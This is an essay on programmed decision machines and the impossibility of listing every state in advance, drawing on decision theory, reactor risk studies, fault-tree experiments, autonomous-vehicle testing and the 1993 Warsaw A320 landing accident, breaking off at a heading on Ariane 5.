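# Programmed Decision Machines, Unanticipated States and the Human in the Loop

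## What a programmed decision machine does

A programmed decision machine is a device or program that identifies the current state from a stored list and carries out the action stored for that state. Examples include thermostats, lift controllers, automatic train brakes and the software that approves or refuses small loans. A "state" here is everything about the present situation, including how it came about, that bears on which action is right. These machines are quick and consistent in the states their designers anticipated, but they can go badly wrong in others. Real situations are too varied for anyone to list beforehand, and a machine with no entry for its situation may act on the entry for a different one.

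Researchers on decision making have often concluded that a human must stay in the loop, able to understand, change or stop the machine's decision before its effects are final. But people also misread situations, and this has contributed to many accidents. Whether the person makes up for the machine's weakness or adds another depends on what each does, so this section begins with a machine simple enough to describe completely.

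### A thermostat in six rows

Take a room thermostat with its dial at 20 °C and a tolerance of one degree either way. This is everything it can do:

| Temperature reading | Boiler at present | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19 °C | Off | Switch on |
| Below 19 °C | On | Leave on |
| 19 to 21 °C | Off | Leave off |
| 19 to 21 °C | On | Leave on |
| Above 21 °C | Off | Leave off |
| Above 21 °C | On | Switch off |

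The two middle rows show why a state has to include some history. At 20 °C, the right action depends on whether the boiler is already running. If it is, the room is warming and the boiler stays on until the reading reaches 21 °C. If not, the room is cooling and the boiler stays off until the reading drops below 19 °C. Without that history, the boiler would keep switching on and off around the set temperature.

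Every possible reading falls into one of three bands, the boiler is either on or off, and each of the six combinations has exactly one action. The table is therefore complete for what the thermostat can measure, but that is a small part of what can happen in a room.

### Simon's two kinds of decision

Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on decisions in organisations, gave the standard account of which decisions suit a table like this. He called decisions programmed to the extent that they are "repetitive and routine" and somebody has worked out a definite procedure for them, so that nobody has to start from scratch each time, and non-programmed to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and unusually consequential" (quoted in Jean-Charles Pomerol and Frédéric Adam's chapter of *Intelligent Decision-making Support Systems*, edited by Gupta, Forgionne and Mora, 2006).

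The phrase "to the extent" makes the distinction one of degree. The adjectives also don't always apply together. An automatic reactor shutdown has enormous consequences, yet it is about as programmed as a decision can be. The boundary between the two kinds of decision also shifts over time. Power, Heavin and Keenan (2019), in *Decision Systems Redux*, a history of the field, quote the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who predicted in 1966 that computers would replace managers only in functions that the managers could spell out, and added that this class of judgments was continuously growing.

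Pomerol and Adam doubt that Simon's distinction is of much practical use. They prefer to distinguish automatic systems from interactive ones, because anyone can observe whether the designer produced a complete model or had to leave part of the work to a person. That seems right, and it clarifies that "programmed" describes how much of a decision someone has written down. A decision that looks routine may still contain a part that nobody has written down. Power and colleagues also define an automated decision system narrowly, as one that chooses among predefined solutions, from specified inputs, for one specific and repetitive task. Their examples include pricing, loan approval and stock trading.

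### Diagnosis and look-ahead

A table of states and actions is a shortened form of a fuller decision process. Pomerol (1997), in *Artificial intelligence and human decision making*, divided decision making into diagnosis, which is identifying the current state, and look-ahead, which is working out the future states that each possible action could lead to. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding Human Decision Making*, diagrammed the full process, and one of their examples, a man wondering whether to take an umbrella on a walk, can illustrate it.

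The perceived current state consists of what the man sees through the window and what he remembers of the morning. He compares it with a file of recorded states (for him, memory) and finds one that matches or comes close: low cloud from the west, as on other wet afternoons. That match is the diagnosis, and it concerns only the past and the present. He also has a set of possible actions, to take the umbrella or leave it, and some expectations, rain or no rain. He uses the file again to picture the future states he could reach from the present one. He ranks the outcomes by preference, and the ranking determines his choice. Real people are less orderly. Pomerol and Adam note that they backtrack when none of the attainable futures pleases them, and that they let their wishes influence their expectations, which the two count as a bias.

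In the example, taking the umbrella is worth 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, while leaving it is worth −2 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is *p*, taking it is worth *p* on average, and leaving it is worth −2*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 4*p*. Taking it is better when *p* is greater than 2 − 4*p*, or when the chance of rain exceeds 40%.

Nobody has to repeat that sum at the front door. The man can store the result as a rule, "above 40% take it, below 40% leave it", and from then on he only has to read the forecast. A designer does the same for a machine. For each state *s* on the list, the designer picks the action *a* with the highest expected value over the events *e* that may follow, and writes it into the table:

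f(*s*) = the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*e* | *s*) · U(*a*, *e*)

Here P is the probability of each event given the state, and U is the value of the result. The designer has already done the look-ahead, so at run time the machine only needs to diagnose the state, *s*.

Pomerol and Adam write that this requires an exhaustive list of the "diagnosable states" and a list of decisions that corresponds to it one to one. The one-to-one condition is stricter than necessary, since the thermostat works well with six states and four actions. Each state needs exactly one action, but several states can share the same action. The states must also be "diagnosable", meaning that the machine's instruments can tell them apart, so a list of every state of the world could still be useless to a machine with only one thermometer.

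Storing the answer also fixes the preferences and expectations that went into it. Suppose the walker is carrying a violin, so that getting wet has a payoff of −10 instead of −2. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 2 − 12*p*, and the chance of rain at which he should take it falls from 40% to about 15%. At a 30% chance of rain he should therefore take it, but under the old rule he would still leave it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), three economists who treat artificial intelligence as a prediction technology, call the work of determining payoffs "judgment", and assume it takes effort because somebody has to think about each potential state. On that view, every row added to a table requires more thought, and nobody has worked out the payoffs for a state that isn't listed.

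People also work from tables. In *Modeling and Using Context*, Brézillon describes subway controllers who delay acting during an incident and gather information until they can tell which known situation they are in. Recognising the situation then triggers an action from a kind of table recorded through experience. This turns a hard choice under uncertainty into a diagnosis, but Brézillon points out that it does not make the problem smaller, because the number of states to tell apart can be as unmanageable as the number of possible futures.

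### What can stand in for the list

Few large machines hold a table with one row per state. Expert systems, the main form of applied artificial intelligence in the 1980s, hold rules of the form "if these conditions, then this conclusion", and one rule can cover many states. Brézillon reproduces a rule from MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections. If the patient has meningitis, the meningitis is bacterial, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, then there is some evidence for either of two organisms, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2. The rule gives a graded diagnosis, and other rules cover treatment. The age condition restricts the rule to adults but doesn't explain anything about the disease. It therefore defines part of the rule's validity range, the set of states in which the rule is reliable. Brézillon calls such clauses burdensome because designers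 can write them only for contexts they have anticipated.

Other programs store past cases, each made up of a problem, the action somebody took and the result. When given a new problem, the program looks for a similar stored case and reuses its action. Unlike a printed table, the file can grow as cases come in, but the choice of action depends on how the program measures similarity.

A trained classifier has no visible list of states. Developers collect examples, such as photographs of a lift doorway, label each one "clear" or "blocked", and adjust the program's numerical parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. A separate instruction closes the doors on "clear" and holds them on "blocked". The recorded states are whatever the photographs happen to cover. Yet the finished program returns a label for any picture, even one quite unlike the training examples, unless the developers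 have given it a way to decline. Brézillon and Pomerol, in *Some comments about knowledge and context*, remark that in automatic pattern recognition the designer provides the knowledge that recognition requires. The designer of a classifier still does this, but indirectly, by choosing examples and labels, and can leave out a state without having decided to.

### Three ways to fail

Back to the thermostat, which can go wrong in three quite different ways.

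If someone leaves a window open in January and the reading falls to 12 °C, the table gives "switch on", and the boiler runs all night while heat escapes through the window. The table has no row for an open window, but the machine does not detect the omission because 12 °C is a valid reading and has a row.

On another day the afternoon sun falls on the thermostat's casing. The room is at 17 °C but the sensor reads 22 °C, so the boiler stays off. This time the list does contain a row for the room's actual state, "below 19 °C, boiler off", but the machine misrecognises the state and matches it to a different row.

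In a house with heating under a thick concrete floor, the same thermostat would diagnose the state correctly, but its stored action would be wrong. The sensor is accurate and the machine picks the correct row every time. But the floor keeps giving out heat for hours after the boiler stops, so switching off above 21 °C is far too late and the room reaches 24 °C.

Brézillon's subway is a real example of a wrong stored action. For many years, drivers responded to a passenger alarm by stopping the train at once, even in a tunnel. They read the alarm correctly, but the company learned from experience that stopping at once was the wrong response, partly because rescuers can reach a sick traveller more easily in a station and partly because a halt in a tunnel can distress passengers with claustrophobia. The company changed the rule to "stop at the next station".

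One could redescribe the concrete floor as a missing state, "room with slow heating", and the boundary between a missing state and a wrong action often depends on how finely the states are divided. The distinction is still useful because each fault needs a different repair. A missing state needs a new row in the table, and perhaps a new sensor; misrecognition needs better measurement or matching; a wrong action needs somebody to redo the look-ahead. The distinction also affects what a human check can catch. A supervisor who compares the thermostat's behaviour with its table will find no fault in any of the three houses, because in each the machine does exactly what the table gives for the reading, so the supervisor has to look at the room to catch the fault.

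### Why a person, and where

The thesis to test is that a person must remain in the loop because the list of states is never complete. A version of this thesis is as old as interactive computing. Power and colleagues quote a 1960 article on cooperation between people and computers, in which J. C. R. Licklider assigned routine evaluations to the machine and wrote that men would "handle the very-low-probability situations when such situations do actually arise".

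Writers reach this conclusion for different reasons. Pomerol and Adam (2008) report that the complexity of human recognition and reasoning led researchers "to leave the human actor in the loop" and to build decision support systems, which help a person decide but leave the decision to that person. In their earlier chapter in the volume by Gupta and colleagues, they argue that an industrial designer can often say in advance what counts as a good product, but managers' preferences are too varied and inconsistent to model, so the manager has to guide the process. Brézillon comes closest to the thesis discussed here, arguing that unexpected problems are the norm and that a system that excludes its users loses the practical experience that could deal with them.

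These arguments give the person different roles. If the machine lacks preferences, a person can sometimes set them in advance and leave, as with a thermostat dial. An incomplete list of states is a harder problem because nobody can specify in advance how to respond to a state nobody has thought of, so somebody has to be available when one occurs.

The claim that the system needs a person somewhere is much weaker than the claim that a person must approve each decision. A boiler may switch on and off dozens of times a day, and no one proposes that the householder approve each switch. The householder notices the cold, finds the open window and shuts it. This counts as being in the loop because a room cools slowly enough for the householder to step in before the effects are final. A driver whose train brakes automatically may not have time to step in, and requiring approval in advance would defeat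 the purpose of the brake. The fact that the machine's list of anticipated states is incomplete supports the weaker claim fairly directly. It supports approval of every decision only if bad decisions look the same as good ones, the harm comes too fast to correct afterwards, and the approver has time to think.

Both claims also assume that a person would do better than the machine, which does not follow from the list being incomplete. A machine that will some day meet a state it has no row for may act wrongly on that day. But a person in the same place, with the same instruments and the same few minutes, might do no better than that machine, or than one that simply stops.

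## Why the list of possible states cannot be completed

The thermostat's table was complete because its designer allowed only three temperature bands and two boiler states, on and off. Designers of larger machines face four obstacles. There are too many combinations to write down. An important variable may be one that nobody thought to describe. Working out the right action for a rare state often takes more effort than it is worth. Finally, the world keeps changing after the designers close the list. Distinguishing these obstacles is useful because they have different remedies. A faster computer, for example, helps with the number of combinations but not with a variable that nobody has thought of.

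### Too many combinations

Suppose a control panel has 30 indicators, each either on or off. Together they can show 2^30 patterns, or 1,073,741,824. An engineer who assigned an action to one pattern every second would need 34 years to finish. One more indicator would double the work. If each of the 30 indicators had three values, the number of patterns would rise from about a billion to about 206 trillion.

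If the right action depends on the panel's last ten readings, the list must cover 2^300 possible histories, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Possible futures multiply in the same way. Pomerol and Adam describe a "combinatory explosion" in strategic decisions, where every event is a long chain of smaller events and planners can examine only a few scenarios.

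Yet the number of possible states is probably the weakest obstacle. A single rule, like those in expert systems, can replace many rows. The rule "if indicator 7 is on, shut down" decides the action for half of the billion patterns. Some nuclear plants also have procedures that group many events into a few physical states. Software testers can reduce the number of cases too. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failure records from several kinds of software in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) and found no failure that needed more than six conditions to coincide. If only pairs of conditions matter, eight well-chosen settings of the 30 indicators cover all four combinations of every pair.

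But these shortcuts require knowledge. The shutdown rule is right only if indicator 7 calls for a shutdown whatever the other 29 show. An engineer who groups patterns together is claiming that the same action is right for all of them. If the claim is wrong, the table still looks complete because every pattern has an action.

### Variables that nobody described

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* set out the standard form of the theory of choice by expected value, defined a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Savage knew that nobody can work with descriptions that complete, and his own example uses only two states. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth in hand that may be good or rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. The three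 choices and two states give six outcomes, ranging from a six-egg omelette to five ruined eggs.

Savage called a simplified model like this a small world, and the fully described one the grand world. Each state of the small world combines many states of the grand world. "The egg is good" covers both the case where the gas has run out and the case where a guest is allergic to eggs. The cook can ignore such differences as long as they don't affect which of the three actions is best. Savage had no general rule for telling when that is so, and thought that choosing a small world depended on judgment and experience. A machine's list is also a small world. The thermostat's designer put "window open" and "window shut" in one row, and the difference between them didn't matter until the January night.

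Pomerol and Adam give the example of the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961. They write that the Kennedy administration never contemplated the scenario that unfolded, or it would not have gone ahead. This is a little too strong, because Senator William Fulbright had argued against the landing beforehand, so at least one person consulted had considered some form of failure. A small world can leave out states because of who contributes to it, as well as because nobody could imagine them.

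John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, met the same difficulty when he tried to state in logic the conditions for an action to succeed. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Even if one adds conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, a reader will still think of another. This is called the qualification problem, and the age clause in MYCIN's rule is one such qualification.

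McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless its facts imply an obstacle. The program concludes that the boat will cross, and withdraws that conclusion if someone adds the fact that the boat leaks. This saves designers from attaching every exception to every rule. The remedy doesn't help with an unreported leak or a hazard that nobody has described, because the program treats both as absent.

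Economists have asked a more basic question, which is whether a model can even represent someone who has left a possibility out. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual kind cannot. It has one complete list of states, and a person knows a fact if it holds in every state that he considers possible. The three economists made some modest demands on the idea of being unaware:

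- Someone who is unaware of a fact does not know it, and does not know that he does not know it.
- Nobody can know that he is unaware of a particular fact, since he would have to have it in mind.
- Someone who is unaware of a fact is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Now take a subway controller who is unaware that a certain tunnel can flood. He must also be unaware of his own unawareness, so he does not know that he doesn't know about it. But nobody ever knows about his own unawareness, in any state. The statement "he does not know of his unawareness" is therefore true in every state on the list, and in the usual model a person knows whatever is true in every state. So the controller does know it, which is a contradiction, and he cannot have been unaware in the first place. In symbols, K(E) is the set of states in which he knows E, U(E) the set in which he is unaware of E, and Ω the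 whole list:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The problem comes from using a single list of states. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006) avoids it by using several lists, some richer than others, so that a person can reason with a poorer list than the theorist's. The probabilities that a machine's designer assigns to the states on a single list add up to 100%, however careful the estimates, so they leave no allowance for a state off the list unless the designer adds an entry for "something else".

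### When a new state turns up

If the controller discovers a missing state, its probability has to come from the old states, whose probabilities already add up to 100%. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, derived a rule for this from conditions on how a person's choices should be consistent as awareness grows. The probabilities of the old states all shrink by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same.

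Take some invented figures for passenger alarms on the subway. The controllers attribute 60% of alarms to a sick passenger, 30% to misuse and 10% to fire. Then an engineer finds that damp can set off the alarm circuit by itself, and estimates that this accounts for 20% of alarms. Everything else now has to fit into the remaining 80%, so each old figure shrinks by a fifth:

| Cause of the alarm | Before | After |
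|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | 60% | 48% |
| Misuse | 30% | 24% |
| Fire | 10% | 8% |
| Damp in the circuit | Not on the list | 20% |

A sick passenger is still twice as likely as misuse and six times as likely as fire. The name comes from its resemblance to ordinary Bayesian updating in reverse. When evidence rules out a state, a Bayesian deletes it and scales up the others in proportion. If the controllers now learn that the circuit is dry, they delete the last row and divide the rest by 0.8, which returns them to 60, 30 and 10.

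The rule helps with a machine's stored actions. If two actions would do equally well in the new state, the choice between them depends only on the ratios among the old states, so the designer need not redo the comparison. But the theory does not supply the 20%, which has to come from somewhere else.

The ratios are also open to question. If the controllers had been recording an alarm as misuse whenever they found no sick passenger and no fire, the damp circuit would explain many of those alarms. Its 20% should then come mostly out of misuse, leaving perhaps 60% for sickness, 10% for misuse and 10% for fire. Philosophers, including Steele and Stefánsson in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), have similarly objected to reverse Bayesianism because learning that a possibility exists can be evidence about the old ones. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because operators often discover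 a new state by finding out that they had been recording it as an old one.

### States not worth settling in advance

Some states are left out of the table even though they are easy to describe. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a choice between a safe action, which pays the same in every state, and a risky action, which pays more than the safe one in some states and less in others. The decision-maker doesn't know beforehand in which states the risky action pays more. Until someone has used judgment to determine this for a given state, the safe action is the better choice there.

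One example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. If the bank is sure the transaction is legitimate, or sure it is fraudulent, the decision is easy. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and by paying a thief.

Suppose the bank neither gains nor loses by refusing a transaction, while approving a certain unusual kind either gains it £10 every time or loses it £20 every time. The bank initially thinks the two equally likely, so it expects to lose £5 per approval on average and refuses. If an analyst studies this kind of transaction, there is an even chance that she will find it worth approving, and the bank then gains £10 on each one. Otherwise the bank keeps refusing. Her study is therefore worth £5 per transaction on average. If it costs £1,000, it is worthwhile only when the bank expects to see more than 200 such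 transactions before it replaces the system.

In general, it pays to settle a state *s* in advance when

N · P(*s*) · v · (R − S) > c

Here N is the number of decisions the machine will make, P(*s*) the probability of the state, v the chance that the risky action turns out to be better, R − S the gain if it does, and c the cost of working out which action is better. A lower cost lets in more states, but as long as analysis costs anything, some states will be too rare to pass the test for any given stakes. Together, these rare states can still come up often. If the bank could name 10,000 kinds of transaction it expects to see once each, studying them all would cost £10 million and bring in £50,000, so it would sensibly study none of them and meet all 10,000 unprepared.

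High stakes can outweigh rarity in this formula. Reactor designers spend years on very unlikely accidents because R − S is enormous. The bigger limitation is that a safe action may not exist. A bank can refuse a payment with little harm, but an aircraft in flight has no comparably safe option. A designer who leaves rare states to a default needs one that is tolerable in all of them, including those that nobody has examined.

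### A world that moves

Even a list that was adequate when its designers finished it becomes less adequate as the world changes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people began wearing face masks. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 89 face-recognition programs that developers had submitted before the pandemic, using photographs with masks added digitally. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka reported that the most accurate programs failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked faces and about 5% of masked faces with the right person. Many otherwise competent programs failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces.

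Sometimes the machine causes the change. Savage's theory separates the decision-maker's actions from events he can't control, but Pomerol and Adam point out that this is a simplification. If a manager changes a price, competitors react, so the action causes an event. Criminals react to a bank's fraud filter in a similar way. They try different transactions, find out which ones the bank approves, and make more of those, so the bank's list goes out of date partly because the bank is using it.

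Differences between installations have a similar effect. A designer may list the possible states of one plant and then install the machine in another that has an added pump or valve, so the list is out of date from the first day.

### Engineers who tried to be complete

American nuclear engineers made one of the most determined attempts at a full list of possible states. Their Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in October 1975, used two kinds of diagram to try to calculate the overall risk of a reactor accident.

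A fault tree starts from a failure and works back through its causes. The engineer joins causes with an "or" gate if any one of them is enough, and with an "and" gate if several must occur together. If cooling stops only when two pumps both fail, and each fails on one occasion in 100, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. If a single flood can disable both pumps, the failures are not independent and that figure is far too low. An event tree works forwards from an event such as a burst pipe, and splits at each safety system according to whether the system works. With ten systems there are up to 1,024 sequences. The study selected a relatively small set of sequences it considered significant from a vast number like these. It put the chance of a core melt at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

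The commission then asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method sound and recommended using it more. But they wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing such trees. Engineers could at most hope for reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. Lewis and colleagues counted a contribution as significant if it would at least double the total risk.

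The group was of "mixed minds" about whether anyone could give that assurance. In the three years since the study came out, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that early signs of any important missed sequence might have appeared. The one possible sign was the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which started when workers used a candle to look for air leaks. Some members concluded that the missing sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that engineers could use the method on anything as complex as a reactor and be highly confident that the known and unknown sequences together posed much less risk than operating experience already implied.

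The group was more united about the margin of error. The study had claimed that its result was accurate to within a factor of five. Lewis and colleagues were sure that this range was too narrow, though they couldn't say by how much. They noted, for instance, that the study had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a melt after one type of accident by a factor of ten, and some of the 98 lacked it. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

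The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, partly disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were probably pessimistic, and that they could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Such a firm limit is hard to accept, because whatever the study left out is by definition unexamined.

Listing a state also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The study had found that small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission had not adjusted its research or regulation to reflect this. Six months later, all three combined in the accident at Three Mile Island.

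### The pruned tree

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether a careful reader would notice what is missing from an incomplete list, using the possible reasons a car won't start. Their full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

The psychologists divided college students into three groups and showed one group the full tree. They removed the starting system, ignition and mischief branches from the second group's tree, and the battery, fuel and other engine problems branches from the third group's. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch shown. In the instructions, the psychologists warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

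Students with the full tree put 7.8 of the 100 delays under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students who couldn't see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 under "all other problems", six times as many. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reported that the figure only doubled, which means it reached about 15. The students spread the other thirty or so delays over the battery, the fuel system and the engine, so leaving out branches distorted the estimate for every remaining branch. In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

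Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as students were. Later, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but still did not adjust fully.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that the main cause of the effect was that people judged how common a problem was by how easily examples came to mind, and the diagram brought only its own branches to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to strengthened the effect. The paper also tested another explanation, that the students had reasonably assumed an authoritative-looking diagram from a researcher showed all the important causes. It varied how credible the cover story was and found that this explanation did not account for the effect.

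A reviewer who signs off a machine's list of states after reading it for omissions is in much the same position as the mechanics. Reviewers should probably write their own lists before seeing the designer's. The figure for "something else" should come from a count of cases wherever one exists, because people in these experiments got that figure wrong.

### Estimating what is missing

A log of past cases can be used to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new type. Suppose a subway company has recorded 10,000 incidents and sorted them into types, and 120 of the types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about 120 in 10,000, or 1.2%. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

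Of the 10,000 incidents in the log, 120 are of a type that occurred only once. Only these, 1.2% of the total, would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999. The next incident should therefore have about a 1.2% chance of being of an unrecorded type. If the company has 1,000 incidents a month, it can expect about 12 of an unrecorded type in the coming month, or slightly fewer, because some of the new types will occur more than once.

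The estimate assumes that incidents occur independently and that their probabilities stay the same, so it doesn't allow for the changes described above. It also depends on how finely the company divides incidents into types. If clerks file everything under "passenger", "train" or "track", no type will have occurred only once and the estimate will fall to zero, although the company has learned nothing new. The 1.2% could be the probability of a single unseen type or the combined probability of thousands.

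Engineers use the "rule of three" to estimate the highest plausible failure rate of a machine that has not yet failed. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on *p*, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that limit is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

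In the 1970s, reactors had a record of 400 reactor-years without a core melt. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/400, or one melt in about 133 reactor-years, so the record could not show that melts were rarer than that. Confirming a rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years from experience alone would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt.

Road vehicles raise the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independent of the other miles, and that the cars remain the same throughout.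 Strictly speaking, a developer who updates the software or moves to a snowier city starts a new count, though discarding the old miles entirely would be excessive.

A situation that arises once in a million miles has a 5% chance of staying unseen for 3 million miles. If there are 1,000 different situations of that rarity, about 50 will still be unseen after 3 million miles, and the cars will run into one of them about once every 20,000 miles. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has called this the heavy tail. When there are very many possible surprises and each is very rare, fixing each one after it appears reduces the total only slowly.

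### How much harm the unseen states could do

Neither calculation contains a term for how bad a new state would be. Two subway companies with the same count of types that occurred once could both arrive at 1.2%, even if one keeps finding new kinds of lost property and the other new kinds of electrical fire. The expected harm from unseen states is their probability multiplied by the average harm they do, and engineers can estimate only the probability from a log. The rule of three is a little more informative, because the engineer chooses what to count as a failure. A bound on fatal crashes covers every fatal crash, even if nobody had listed its cause, but it limits only how often such crashes happen and not how many people each one kills.

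The international standard for this problem in road vehicles is ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019. It deals with harm from a vehicle that has no broken parts, for example when a working camera fails to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard divides driving scenarios in two ways:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Keep, and enlarge | Redesign or restrict the vehicle until the risk is acceptable |
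| Unknown to the developers | No action needed | Search for them, so that they become known |

The 2019 version called the bottom right-hand corner "unknown unsafe". Developers shrink this area by driving on real roads, running simulations and deliberately varying the conditions, and then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can't measure the area directly, so they base their case on how thoroughly they have searched and how rarely they now find anything new. Essentially the same argument divided the Lewis group, though developers now have better tools for the search.

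Much recent work tries to speed up that search. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that dangerous moments are so rare in driving data that a program learning from it gets very little information about them. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the simulated cars around a test vehicle to drive dangerously at critical moments, dropped the uneventful stretches from the training data, and corrected the results statistically for the extra danger. They reported that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. In 2025 the self-driving company Waymo released *WOD-E2E*, a collection of 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours long, which its researchers selected because each shows a kind of situation with a frequency below 0.03% in everyday driving.

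These methods are good at finding rare arrangements of familiar things, such as a cyclist swerving just as a van brakes, which probably account for much of the danger. They help less with variables that nobody described, because a simulator contains only the kinds of object and behaviour that its programmers put into it, and a collection of rare recordings contains only what has already happened in front of a camera. The harm that results from an unseen state will also depend on which stored action the machine carries out, and the developers chose all of those actions for other states.

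## How a machine acts on the wrong state: four accidents

In each of these four accidents, a machine in working order carried out a stored action in a state its designers had not chosen that action for. Investigators recovered enough data to show what the sensors measured, which state the program identified and what it did next. Together, the accidents cover the three kinds of failure the thermostat illustrated (a missing state, misrecognition and a wrong stored action), and some involve more than one.

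### Warsaw, 1993: an aircraft on one leg

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 operating as Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people aboard. An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers that redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that rise to destroy lift. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air. Two years earlier, a reverser had deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and everyone aboard died. To prevent them from deploying in flight, the A320's program kept both systems locked until it identified the state as "on the ground".

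It did this from measurements at the two main legs of the landing gear, one under each wing. A leg counted as compressed when it carried at least 6.3 tonnes. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions, which amount to this table:

| Both legs compressed? | Wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots? | Spoilers | Reversers |
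|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Locked | Locked |
| No | Yes | Released | Locked |
| Yes | No | Released | Released |
| Yes | Yes | Released | Released |

The crew had added 20 knots to their approach speed because other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. They also banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots (315 km/h). At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The left leg did not register as compressed until nine seconds and 755 metres later, and until then the aircraft was in the state shown in the first row of the table. Four seconds after the first touch, the pilots set the reverser levers to full, but the reversers stayed locked and the pilots could not override the lock.

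The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed, and began to work about four seconds after the left leg registered, or 13 seconds after the first touch. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. A passenger and one of the two pilots died. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the aircraft would have stopped just short of the end of the runway if it had slowed from its first touch at the average rate it later achieved.

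The condition for releasing the spoilers was partly circular. Spoilers put weight on the wheels by reducing the wings' lift, but the program released them only after there was weight on the wheels. The alternative condition, wheel speed, required both sets of wheels to spin up, and the left set could not because it had little or no grip on the wet runway.

This was misrecognition, because the program had an entry for an aircraft on the ground, with the right action stored for it, but matched the landing to "in flight". Its readings were accurate, unlike those of the thermostat in the sun, since the left leg was not compressed. But the designers had defined "on the ground" as weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels on both. The radio altimeter read zero almost throughout and the nosewheel touched down after three seconds, but neither was part of the definition. One could equally say that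 the list lacked a state called "landed on one leg".

The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and the design of the aircraft as a factor that limited what they could do. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the crew could still have climbed away and tried again. The commission also concluded that the bounce of the right leg gave the pilots the false impression that both legs were down. The program made the opposite error and treated the aircraft as still in flight after it had touched down.

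### Ariane 5, 1996: a working unit treated as a broken one

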